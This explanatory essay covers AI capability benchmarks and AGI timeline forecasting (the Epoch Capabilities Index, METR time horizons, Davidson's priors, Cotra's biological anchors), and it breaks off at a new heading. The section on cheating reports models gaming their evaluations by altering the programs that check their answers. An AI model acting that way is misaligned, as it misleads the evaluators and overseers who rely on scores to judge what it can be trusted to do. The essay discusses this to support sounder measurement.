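When a benchmark becomes saturated, testers move to a harder one, so models released a few years apart may have few tests in common. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, places these models on one scale. It estimates every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty together, assuming that a model's score on a benchmark depends on its ability minus the benchmark's difficulty. In the index's basic form, the log-odds of a correct answer equal this difference multiplied by a slope specific to the benchmark.

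A simple example has two models and two benchmarks, and both benchmarks have a slope of 1. Model A scores 73% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the hard one. Those scores correspond to log-odds of +1 and −1, so the hard benchmark is two units more difficult. Model B takes only the hard benchmark and scores 73%, which places it two units above model A. The method then predicts that B would score 95% on the easy benchmark, which it has not taken. With real data, hundreds of scores overlap and partly disagree, so a computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that fit them best.

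The units in this calculation are arbitrary. Multiplying every ability and difficulty by ten and dividing every slope by ten leaves the predicted scores unchanged, but puts model B 20 units above model A. Adding 100 to every ability and difficulty also leaves the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI must therefore choose a zero point and a unit by convention, as with a temperature scale. If the formula fits, a ten-point gain multiplies a model's odds on a given benchmark by a fixed factor, whatever its starting score. But the factor differs between benchmarks, and it doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of useful work or a fixed distance from human ability. An ECI score also includes no human baseline, so a high score alone can't show that a model has surpassed any person.

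Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, thinks every measure of AI has this problem. Statements such as "progress is exponential" or "this model was a big leap" require an interval scale, on which each unit represents the same amount of improvement, just as each degree Celsius represents the same amount of warming. He argues that no such scale exists for AI capability. Benchmarks can rank models fairly well, but a small increase in score may reflect a huge gain in ability or almost none.

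His objection is much weaker against claims that a machine has surpassed people, because those claims require only a ranking, and a fair test of both on the same tasks can provide one. The objection matters when a forecaster wants to know how far ahead people still are, or how many years machines will take to catch up.

### What machines have passed so far

FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's hardest set of mathematics problems. At its launch in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 97.6% of a corrected set of 43, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Few mathematicians, if any, could do as well alone, because the problems come from many specialised fields. Determining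 whether a team of specialists could match the model in a few weeks would require a measured baseline for such a team.

The ARC Prize Foundation designs puzzles that people find easy and machines find hard. Its *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a set of interactive environments that humans can solve completely, and the best AI model at the time scored 0.5%. In July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%, though it scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, the foundation's first set of puzzles. Its nearly perfect results on the first test had not carried over to the later one. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the software around it.

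Even the higher score can't establish that Astra surpasses people, because people already solve every environment. FrontierMath is hard enough to show superhuman ability, but the percentage alone doesn't include a human comparison.

Such rapid gains make it hard to maintain a stable measure. Sarma and colleagues found that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years. FrontierMath Tier 4 lasted about fourteen months, and ARC-AGI-3 lasted less than six if the 99.9% score counts.

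### How one model can get two scores

The difference between Astra's two scores came from the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions during a test. The ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports a score of 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that included features OpenAI designed for managing what the model keeps in view as it works.

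The foundation compares the 62.7% score with those of other models, which is reasonable because they had the same harness. The 99.9% score is still evidence of what a machine can do. People play with their own memory, and a harness that helps a model keep track of earlier moves may only supply memory the model lacks. The score would be weaker evidence if the harness contained hints about the puzzles. A forecaster should take the 99.9% seriously when asking whether any machine can match people on these puzzles, but should compare 30.16% with 62.7% to see how much models improved between July and September.

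Most harness effects are smaller. When METR moved from its own testing software to Inspect, a widely used alternative, it ran five models on the same tasks under both. The estimated horizon of OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, while that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 minutes to 164. The confidence intervals overlapped heavily, and only GPT-4o and OpenAI's o3 showed a significant difference, both doing better under the older software.

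### Cheating, faulty problems and contamination

A model can also score well by exploiting the scoring system, such as by altering the program that checks its answer. Testers then have to decide how to treat the attempt. In June 2026, METR gave three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored cheating, and did not consider the figures robust.

The way testers count cheating can greatly change the result. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at eight-hour tasks, succeeding honestly in eight, failing in six and cheating in six. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 40% and the horizon is below eight hours. If it counts as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon is well above eight hours. If the tester discards the cheating attempts, the rate is 57% (8 out of 14). Counting cheating as failure makes sense when the question is what work the model can be trusted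 to do, but it may understate ability, because a model that cheats might also have been able to solve the task honestly.

Faulty problems can hold scores down. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems with automatic tests to check the solutions. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. If the tests for those 82 or so problems rejected every correct solution, a perfect and honest programmer would score about 84%, and a machine could score higher by remembering what the tests expect.

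Epoch AI also found errors in its own benchmark. Its June 2026 revision, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, so the early scores of about 5% and the later 97.6% come from different versions of the test. The errors might have lowered the 2025 scores by a few points, but they cannot plausibly explain most of a rise that large.

Contamination, which occurs when test problems or their answers appear in a model's training data, raises scores instead. The model can then answer from memory, so the test no longer shows how it would handle a new problem. OpenAI's audit found that leading models had seen some of the SWE-bench problems in training. Sarma and colleagues report documented contamination across widely used tests and recommend keeping some problems secret, adding new ones every month, or generating them during the test. Outsiders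 have more difficulty checking a secret test for faulty problems, so using secrecy to prevent contamination may leave more of those faults uncorrected.

### METR's tests of judgment

Most of these tests are also limited to problems whose answers a computer can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration mainly in measures of programming and mathematics. Companies have trained models specifically for both, which is easier when answers can be checked automatically. Progress may be slower on work that a person has to judge. For instance, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of its own two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026.

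In November 2026, METR published new measurements by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

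The results of the design task are not entirely clear. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, but also that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both can be true if the bar is lower than real usefulness, or if the first statement is mostly about older models. Either way, models had improved at the task but still fell short of dependable expert work.

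Such tests come closer to measuring the judgment a superhuman AI researcher would need, but human scoring has its own limits. When experts' opinions set the standard, a machine that agrees with them perfectly has only matched them. If the machine has a better idea than the judges, they may fail to recognise its merit and mark it down. To show that a machine has overtaken experts at research design, someone would have to carry out both sets of proposals and compare the results, which could take months. METR's Matt Putz expects that trends will remain difficult to establish on tasks that are hard to verify.

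### A checklist for claims that a machine has beaten people

1. Who were the people? "Better than humans" could refer to typical adults, specialists or the best specialist in the world.
2. Is the human score an average, one person's best result or everything that anyone in the group solved?
3. How many people took part, and is the machine's lead larger than the uncertainty in their average?
4. Did both sides have the same instructions, tools and number of attempts? Would the people have won with more time or better pay?
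5. Can anyone score higher than the people did? If they already had full marks, the machine can only have drawn level.
6. Which harness did the model use, who designed it, and did competing models have the same one?
7. Has anyone independent checked the answers? A lead of three points means little if a tenth of the problems are faulty.
8. Could the problems have been in the training data, and does the result hold on problems written afterwards?
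9. How many attempts involved cheating, and does the verdict change if they count as failures?
10. If the claim gives a time horizon, how many tasks were at least that long, and how many of those did people actually complete under timing?

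## Starting estimates from history and from computing needs

A forecaster can make an estimate before looking at any test scores, then use it to check what the latest results suggest. One method is to look at how often comparable efforts have succeeded and how long they took. Another is to estimate how much computation a human-level system would need and when somebody could afford it. Researchers at Open Philanthropy wrote the best-known example of each. The first put the chance of AGI by 2100 at 20%, and the second put the chance of a similar event by 2052 at 50%.

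### Counting years of failure

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, imagines someone who has been isolated since 1956, the year AI research began. This person has since learned only how much effort went into the field and that nobody has built AGI, which Davidson defines as programs that do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He asks how likely this person should think AGI is in the coming years. The answer is a prior, a belief held before considering further evidence such as what current systems can do.

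Davidson treats each year of research as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. He adapts Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Before the first trial, the forecaster imagines X earlier observations, exactly one of which was a success, so the first trial has a 1/X chance of success. After N real failures, there is one success among X + N observations, so the next trial has a 1/(X + N) chance.

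The chance that the next m trials all fail is a product of such fractions:

(X+N−1)/(X+N) × (X+N)/(X+N+1) × … × (X+N+m−2)/(X+N+m−1)

Each denominator cancels the numerator that follows it, which leaves (X+N−1)/(X+N+m−1). The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (X+N−1)/(X+N+m−1) = m/(X+N+m−1)

The imagined observations are a shortcut for a calculation with Bayes' rule. The forecaster spreads belief over the possible values of the unknown chance p, in proportion to (1 − p)^(X−2). Each failure multiplies that expression by (1 − p), and after N failures the average value of p is 1/(X + N). When X is 2, every value of p is equally likely at the start, which is Laplace's original rule. Before any trials, the chance of success within the first X − 1 trials is 50%, so setting X = 300 means believing at the start that AGI had a 50% chance of arriving within 299 years.

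The table applies the formula to the ten years from the start of 2026. The later start date is 2012, when the neural network AlexNet won an image-recognition contest and set off the current wave of AI research.

| Chance on the first trial | Trials counted from | Failures so far | Calculation | Chance of AGI in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1956 | 70 | 10/81 | 12% |
| 1/300 | 1956 | 70 | 10/379 | 3% |
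| 1/2 | 2012 | 14 | 10/25 | 40% |
| 1/300 | 2012 | 14 | 10/323 | 3% |

Moving the start date more than triples the answer when X is 2 but barely changes it when X is 300. Someone who began with even odds has only the failures as a reason for doubt, so the answer depends on how many are counted. That number hardly matters to someone who already expected AGI to take centuries, because they learn little from a few decades of failure.

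The 40% comes from assuming that researchers had a 50% chance of building AGI in 2012 alone, rather than from a finding about modern AI. The same assumption implies a 91% chance within the first ten years. Davidson's main objection to Laplace's rule is that it makes early success too likely, since ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. The rule's answers also change with trivial choices, such as counting months instead of years, which raises the 91% to 99%.

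A forecaster who starts the count in 2012 has to argue that earlier failures are weak evidence about later efforts. Davidson considers a similar argument for 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable. He also considers 5000 BC, because people have always tried to save themselves work. Counting every year since then as a full trial reduces the chance of AGI by 2036 to about 0.2% for every value of X he tries. But technology changed slowly for most of that time. If he weights the years by economic growth, the period before 1956 counts as only 220 modern years, and for X = 100 the chance rises to 4%.

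### Choosing the comparison

Davidson estimated X from four reference classes, which are groups of past cases that might resemble the development of AGI. He thinks the most informative class is ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build. His eleven examples took a median of 75 years. Because such lists over-represent successes, he cautiously estimates a 25% chance of AGI within a century of effort, which makes X about 300.

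The other classes suggest different values for X. If history contains two developments that changed work and society as much as AGI would, X should be above 130. Davidson also reasons that scientific fields were pursuing about ten transformative technologies in 2020 and would probably complete fewer than one in a decade, which suggests an X above 100. Mathematicians have about a 1 in 170 chance each year of solving a given notable open conjecture. That class has the best data, but he thinks it is the least informative because building AGI is not much like proving a theorem. He settles on a range of 100 to 1,000, with a central value of 300, and calls all the supporting arguments fairly weak.

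Davidson then replaces calendar years with measures of effort. In one variant, a trial is a 1% increase in the total years of work that AI researchers have ever done. He takes 4.3% a year as the normal growth of a research field and about 11% as the growth of AI research, so each calendar year counts as about two and a half ordinary ones (the ratio of the logarithms of 1.11 and 1.043). The 16 years from 2020 to 2036 become about 40 trials, following about 159 failures instead of 64. With X = 300, the formula gives 8%, twice the result for calendar years.

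In the other variant, a trial is a 1% increase in the computation used for the largest training run. That computation had been growing much faster than the number of researchers. Davidson averages over two assumptions about the cost of the most expensive run by 2036, $100 million and $100 billion, and gets a central estimate of 15%. His results for the chance of AGI by 2036, given that nobody had built it by 2020, are as follows.

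| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, counted from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computation in the largest run | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |
| Weighted combination | 1% | 8% | 18% | – |

In the central case, the combination starts with a 10% weight on AGI being impossible. It also reduces the weight on versions that gave a high probability of AGI before 2020. Its central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2100 is 20%, with a range of 5% to 35%.

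AGI may need all of several separate advances, in memory, planning, vision and much else, rather than a single invention. Davidson tested how this would affect the forecast by requiring several independent achievements while keeping the chance of AGI within the first century fixed. For X = 300 and calendar-year trials, the chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and 6.9% with a hundred. Needing several achievements makes early success very unlikely, so more of the fixed probability falls in later decades. The result depends on not knowing how many achievements remain, and the estimate could fall if a forecaster had good reason to think that several hard ones did.

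### Estimating the computation a mind would need

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) uses far more information about how AI works. It forecasts transformative AI (TAI), which the research group Convergence Analysis loosely defines as AI capable of changing society at least as much as the industrial or agricultural revolution did. Moravec and Kurzweil had compared computers with the processing power of a working brain, but Cotra estimated the computation needed to train a system with a brain's abilities (*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, 2025).

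Her unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on a computer. For systems built like today's neural networks, she uses this formula:

training computation = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of operations the system uses to do as much thinking as a person does in one second. Cotra's central value is 10^16, ten times her central estimate for the brain, to allow for 2020 designs being less efficient. P is the number of parameters, the values adjusted during training, and she centres it on 3 × 10^14, slightly fewer than the brain's synapses. K × P^α is the number of training examples, with K and α taken from research on how much more data larger networks need.

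H is the effective horizon, roughly how many seconds of activity it takes to tell whether the system did better or worse. Cotra calls it her biggest source of uncertainty. A system that handles customer calls could learn from each reply, or at worst from each call of a few minutes. But some human abilities may exist because natural selection tested them over whole generations, and training a machine to match them might require examples that last years. Lengthening the horizon from one second to one year multiplies the computation by about 30 million. Her median estimate for these networks therefore ranges from 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP, depending on the horizon.

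Cotra combines three versions of this calculation with three other comparisons, or anchors, and gives some weight to the possibility that all six are too low.

| Anchor | What training would require | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | About as much computation as a brain performs while a child grows up | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Examples lasting seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Examples of intermediate length | 30% |
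| Neural network, long horizon | Examples lasting up to several years | 15% |
| Genome | A system with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | As much computation as all animal nervous systems performed over evolutionary history | 10% |
| None of these | More than the anchors suggest | 10% |

To estimate the supply of computation, Cotra projected how fast computing would become cheaper, how much more developers would spend on a training run, and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the computation needed for a given result. Together, these trends determine the growth of effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. In Open Philanthropy's example, one operation with 2025 software does the work of ten with 2020 software. The chance of transformative AI by a given year depends on how much of the distribution of computing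 requirements falls below the supply available by then.

*Astral Codex Ten*'s essay *Biological Anchors* reports that Cotra's original forecast gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. In 2022 she brought her personal median forward to 2040 and gave a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, according to Convergence Analysis. Epoch AI's review of such forecasts notes that she had lowered the bar for what would count as transformative and become more confident that larger neural networks would reach it.

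### The estimate that went wrong

By 2026 there were enough data to check the supply side. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a later essay on the same blog, compares Cotra's inputs with measurements collected by Epoch AI. Her projections of spending and hardware prices were close, but she expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and they became about 200% more efficient. Because of this and smaller errors in the same direction, she projected that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold.

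Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a study of image-recognition programs, in which the computation needed to match AlexNet's 2012 performance halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly optimise a system nobody has built. Even the unadjusted rate is an improvement of only about 1.7 times a year. The larger problem was that matching an old result in image recognition had become easy, and later research found much faster progress on harder tasks.

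The table uses a simplified calculation to show how much this matters. It starts from the roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP used to train GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, and holds each growth rate constant.

| Training requirement | Reached at 3.6× a year | Reached at 10.7× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 (a simple lifetime estimate) | 2021 | 2021 |
| 10^31 (short-horizon median) | 2034 | 2027 |
| 10^38 (long-horizon median) | 2046 | 2034 |
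| 10^41 (evolution) | 2052 | 2037 |

The faster rate brings the long-horizon date forward by twelve years, which shows why a model with sensible anchors could still give a date that now looks late to many forecasters. These dates are not Cotra's forecasts, because her model spreads probability across the anchors and doesn't hold all growth rates constant.

Correcting the growth rate may not explain the whole change in such models, though. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* cites a recalculation by John Crox that moved the AGI date in Davidson's later compute-based model to 2030. One update of that model that also arrives at about 2030 cuts the training requirement as well as correcting the growth rate. It lowers the requirement from 10^36 to about 10^32 effective FLOP, on the grounds that current systems can probably already automate between 1% and 10% of AI research tasks. At 10.7-fold growth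 per year, it would take almost four years to cover those four orders of magnitude.

### Objections to the anchors

Critics point out that the anchors differ enormously. Epoch AI puts the full range at 10^24 to 10^52 FLOP, or 28 orders of magnitude. Because growth is exponential, a thousandfold error in the requirement moves the date by only about five years at the slower growth rate and three at the faster one, but the full range still covers 50 years at the slower rate. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* also argues that the extreme anchors roughly cancel out, and that keeping only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days would barely change the result. Its author can't tell whether this is due to good design or luck.

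The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky distrusted the biological anchors and expected new ideas to make the calculation obsolete, much as engineers who couldn't build an aeroplane in 1900 were building them routinely by 1920. A brain's computation might then be a poor guide to what a differently designed machine needs. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the critique targeted assumptions the report explicitly doesn't make about how transformative AI will be developed.

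So far each side has been partly right. No new approach has replaced large neural networks, and their progress has followed computation closely, as Cotra assumed. But Yudkowsky also argued that her date was too late, because either neural networks would succeed sooner or researchers would find something better before then. Most revisions since have been toward earlier dates.

The modest version of the method survives this objection best. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agrees with most of the specific weaknesses that critics raise but still finds the anchors useful for limiting the range of plausible dates. For example, if training on the scale of evolution would probably produce intelligence, the computing requirement is unlikely to be much higher. Even that limit isn't secure, because the evolution anchor counts only the computation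 inside nervous systems and leaves out the computation needed to simulate a world for the animals to live in.

The weights are also open to dispute, since no experiment can show that the genome anchor deserves 10% rather than 2%. Cotra's best guess gives an 18% chance of transformative AI by 2036, while her conservative and aggressive settings give 2% and 45%. Davidson also sets his weights by intuition, and he offers readers a tool for trying their own. He says he sometimes adjusted inputs after considering whether the resulting probability seemed reasonable. This can help catch a bad input, but it also lets his existing opinion influence the answer, so the estimate is less independent than the formulas make it appear.

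A less obvious fault concerns the inputs that Cotra did not weight. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research objected that she used single values instead of ranges for quantities such as the rate of algorithmic progress. This made the model overconfident. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* notes that the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those its author now considers typical. A range for algorithmic progress would have shown how strongly the result depended on that input.

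### How Epoch AI rated the models

Epoch AI asked its staff how likely each model's assumptions and method were to be essentially accurate, then averaged their answers to set each model's weight. Biological anchors received half the weight and semi-informative priors received 28%. The review uses survey and forecasting-site figures from 2022, so these ratings predate most of the evidence above.

Another 16% of the weight went to a model based on how many times the world economy doubled between past transformations such as the industrial revolution. It gave an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2050. The last two models received 3% each. One counts the scientific insights AI still needs and assumes they arrive at a steady pace, which also gave 8% by 2050. The other estimates when people could scan a human brain and run a copy of it on a computer, and gave 25%.

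The weighted average probability across the five models was 27% by 2050 and 54% by 2100, with a median of 2089. None of the models has a median near that year. Two have medians of 2052 and 2064, and the other three have medians beyond 2100. The average also depends heavily on who rates the models. One staff member gave biological anchors a weight of 83% and semi-informative priors 8%, while another gave them 42% and 50%.

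Forecasts based on judgment rather than an explicit model had a combined median of 2045. Epoch AI suggests these forecasters probably focused more on recent progress in AI than on historical base rates.

### What the estimates are worth in late 2026

Semi-informative priors cannot reflect any of the progress since 2020. With yearly trials and X = 300, the chance of AGI in the next year was 1 in 364 at the start of 2020 and 1 in 370 at the start of 2026. It fell because the formula counts only the six additional years without AGI. In 2021 Davidson thought his near-term figures were too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. Now that AI systems complete programming tasks that take people many hours, leaving out current capabilities probably makes the figures too low.

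The formula is still useful because it shows that, contrary to a common argument, seventy years of failed predictions are not enough on their own to make AGI very unlikely in the next decade. Even an absurdly hopeful person who gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving in 1956 should give it a 12% chance of arriving in the ten years from 2026. To get below 3%, a forecaster must have thought from the beginning that AGI would probably take centuries, and should be able to say why.

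*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says Cotra's median in the 2050s is no longer plausible. That is too strong a description of expert opinion, because the Forecasting Research Institute panel's conditional median is still 2050. Sarma and colleagues find that compute-based models now centre on the 2030s. They also want independent teams to test these models' assumptions as thoroughly as scientists test climate models.

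The same essay claims that the short-horizon anchor is already ruled out, because AI systems can do tasks that take people hours and are still not AGI. This confuses METR's time horizon, which is the length of a task, with Cotra's, which is how long training must wait to learn whether the system did well. At the essay's own growth rate, effective compute would be about 10^30 FLOP in late 2026, a tenth of the short-horizon median. The evidence against the simple lifetime estimate is better, since training runs passed 10^24 FLOP years ago without producing AGI.

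Because Cotra's model keeps its inputs separate, a forecaster can replace the one that failed and keep the rest. If the requirement is 10^35 FLOP, which is between her short-horizon and long-horizon medians, growth of 10.7 times a year from 10^30 FLOP in late 2026 would reach it in about five years. If limits on money, chips or electricity cut growth to 3.6 times a year, it would take nine years.

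## Extending a measured trend

Computing power is only an input to AI research. A forecaster can instead extend a trend in what machines can do. This requires choosing a measure of capability, the period of past data to fit, the shape of the curve, and the threshold that counts as exceeding human capability. The forecast date should reflect the uncertainty in all four choices.

The usual measure is METR's time horizon. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead consider it the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate coding, despite its flaws (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

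### From 16 hours to a working year

If the horizon grows exponentially, it doubles in equal periods of time, and the calculation is short:

days to the threshold = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ present horizon)

The table starts from a present horizon of 16 hours, the figure for Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, and counts from the end of that month. Reaching a working month, about 167 hours, would take 3.4 doublings. Reaching a working year, about 2,000 hours, would take 7.0.

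| Doubling time | Data fitted | Working month | Working year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Since 2024 | 300 days (January 2027) | 620 days (December 2027) |
| 131 days | Since 2023 | 440 days (June 2027) | 910 days (September 2028) |
| 196.5 days | Since 2019 | 665 days (January 2028) | 1,370 days (December 2029) |

All three doubling times come from the table METR published in January 2026 and differ only in the period fitted. The choice of period alone shifts the forecast date for AI completing tasks that take a person a working month by one year, and tasks that take a working year by two years.

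The starting point is uncertain too. METR's interval for Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. With a doubling time of 131 days, the trend reaches a working month in about 560 days from the bottom of that interval and about 210 days from the top. An error in the starting point shifts every later date by the same amount, but the effect of an error in the doubling time grows with each doubling, so the doubling time matters more for distant thresholds.

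The working month is 140 days away with the highest start and the fastest growth, and 840 days away with the lowest start and the slowest growth. Neither combination is very likely. A better method is to draw a start, a doubling time, a curve and a threshold at random, calculate the date, and repeat this thousands of times to get a distribution of dates.

The AI Futures Project's model works roughly this way and produces wide ranges. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) forecasts when an automated coder will arrive if companies go as fast as is technically feasible. Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance by January 2027, 50% by November 2027 and 90% by April 2030. Lifland's dates for the same probabilities were June 2027, January 2030 and October 2070.

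### Which years to fit

A long period includes more models, so one odd result matters less, but a short period is more relevant if the trend has changed. METR's estimate from the data since 2023 has a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days. METR gives no interval for the 89-day estimate, which uses fewer models.

The choice of tasks also affects the estimated doubling time. On METR's older set, the doubling time was 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. The new tasks lowered the horizons of early models and raised those of recent ones, which made the trend line steeper. A later fit by METR, which Poleg reports on a page tracking the trend, gives a doubling time of about 188 days for the whole period and 129 days since 2023.

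Forecasters who relied on the long-run trend have recently predicted too little progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reviews a forecast she made that January, when the best horizon was about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and she raised her median to 24 hours in case growth had sped up. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and she judged her forecast much too conservative.

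Something similar happened with the time horizon for tasks that models must do without writing out their reasoning. According to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, researchers who fitted data from 2019 to April 2026 expected this horizon to reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. GPT-6 Astra probably reached 15 to 40 minutes in September 2026, though the model came close to saturating the test.

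These misses favour the shorter periods, but less strongly than they seem to. Cotra notes that the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) argues in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that with intervals this wide, the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be a statistical artefact. He quotes METR's David Rein, who called the measurement "extremely noisy".

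Even if the faster growth is real, it may not last. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold on METR's original trend. The post predicts a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizeable share of spending on computation. While that share was small, companies could increase their spending on reinforcement learning much faster than their total budgets. Once the share is large, that spending can grow only about as fast as the budgets do.

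The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) provides a check that doesn't depend on METR's tasks alone. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. Growth since then has been fairly steady. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, gives Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

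As a rule of thumb, about five ECI points have corresponded to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At that rate, 14 points a year means a doubling every 130 days, and 8 points a year means one about every 230 days. The 130-day figure is reassuringly close to METR's 131 days, but it is not an independent confirmation, because the rule comes from models that METR had tested.

Data from inside Anthropic suggest a later acceleration. The company's own index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos avanzan al doble de velocidad que antes* (2026). The comparison depends on the choice of period, because growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributes most of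 the acceleration to AI's help with research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

The data since 2023 are probably the best basis for a central estimate. They leave out years when models could do only tasks lasting seconds, and include enough models to give a usable interval. The 89-day and 196.5-day rates should still get some weight, because neither a further speed-up nor a return to the old pace would be surprising.

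### Three curves through the same points

Exponential growth means a constant doubling time. On a faster-than-exponential curve, each doubling takes less time than the one before. An S-shaped curve looks exponential at first, then flattens as it approaches a ceiling. The table starts each curve at 16 hours.

| Curve | Working month | Working year |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential: every doubling takes 131 days | 440 days | 910 days |
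| Faster than exponential: the next doubling takes 131 days, and each later one takes 10% less time than the last | 390 days | 680 days |
| S-shaped: early doublings take 131 days, with a ceiling at 200 hours | 770 days | Never |

All three curves would have looked much the same in the past. Growth from one hour to 16 hours takes 523 days on the exponential curve and 538 on the S-shaped one, and no benchmark could detect a difference of 15 days. Over the same range, the faster-than-exponential curve stays within about 16% of a plain exponential that doubles every 171 days. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from about half its estimate to more than twice it, so a 16% difference would be too small to detect.

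On the faster-than-exponential curve, the doubling times add up to ten times the first one, so the horizon becomes infinite after 1,310 days. The starting horizon doesn't affect that date, so a model that began at 16 seconds would reach infinity on the same day. Long forecasts from such a curve therefore depend mostly on the assumption that each doubling time is 10% shorter than the last, a figure nobody has measured well.

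There is still reason to expect the doubling time for task length to shorten somewhat. AI 2027 argued that going from one-week tasks to one-year tasks takes fewer new skills than going from one-hour tasks to one-week tasks. A system that can notice and correct its own mistakes might also keep working almost indefinitely. But companies have far fewer examples of year-long projects to train on, and each attempt takes longer to judge.

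A single result can settle little about whether a forecast curve is right. In August 2025 the forum user tdko pointed out that GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, while AI 2027's faster-than-exponential line reached four hours by the end of the year. tdko considered this strong evidence against the line. The year did end well short of four hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached only about one hour in February 2026. But Claude Mythos Preview reached about four hours that spring, so the line was off by months. In August 2026 Lifland and his co-authors estimated that progress had been 70–90% as fast as AI 2027 predicted.

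Based on public models alone, Mythos Preview can be described as a single jump, with the same rate of progress before and after it. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that this was a valid claim but thinks the data on Anthropic's unreleased models rule it out. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of its successors.) A single jump would move all the forecast dates forward by the same amount, while a faster rate of progress would move later dates forward by more.

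Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of AI forecasts, objects to extending any of these lines very far. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he calls the mistake the "trillion pound baby fallacy", after a baby that doubles its weight in four months and is assumed to go on doubling. He is right that exponential growth in the real world ends, whether because of money, physics or something else, but a forecaster can't infer from that when it will end. The horizon has doubled about eight times since GPT-4, and reaching a working year requires seven more doublings, so the trend would have to last about as long again for the forecast to hold.

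### No agreed horizon for human level

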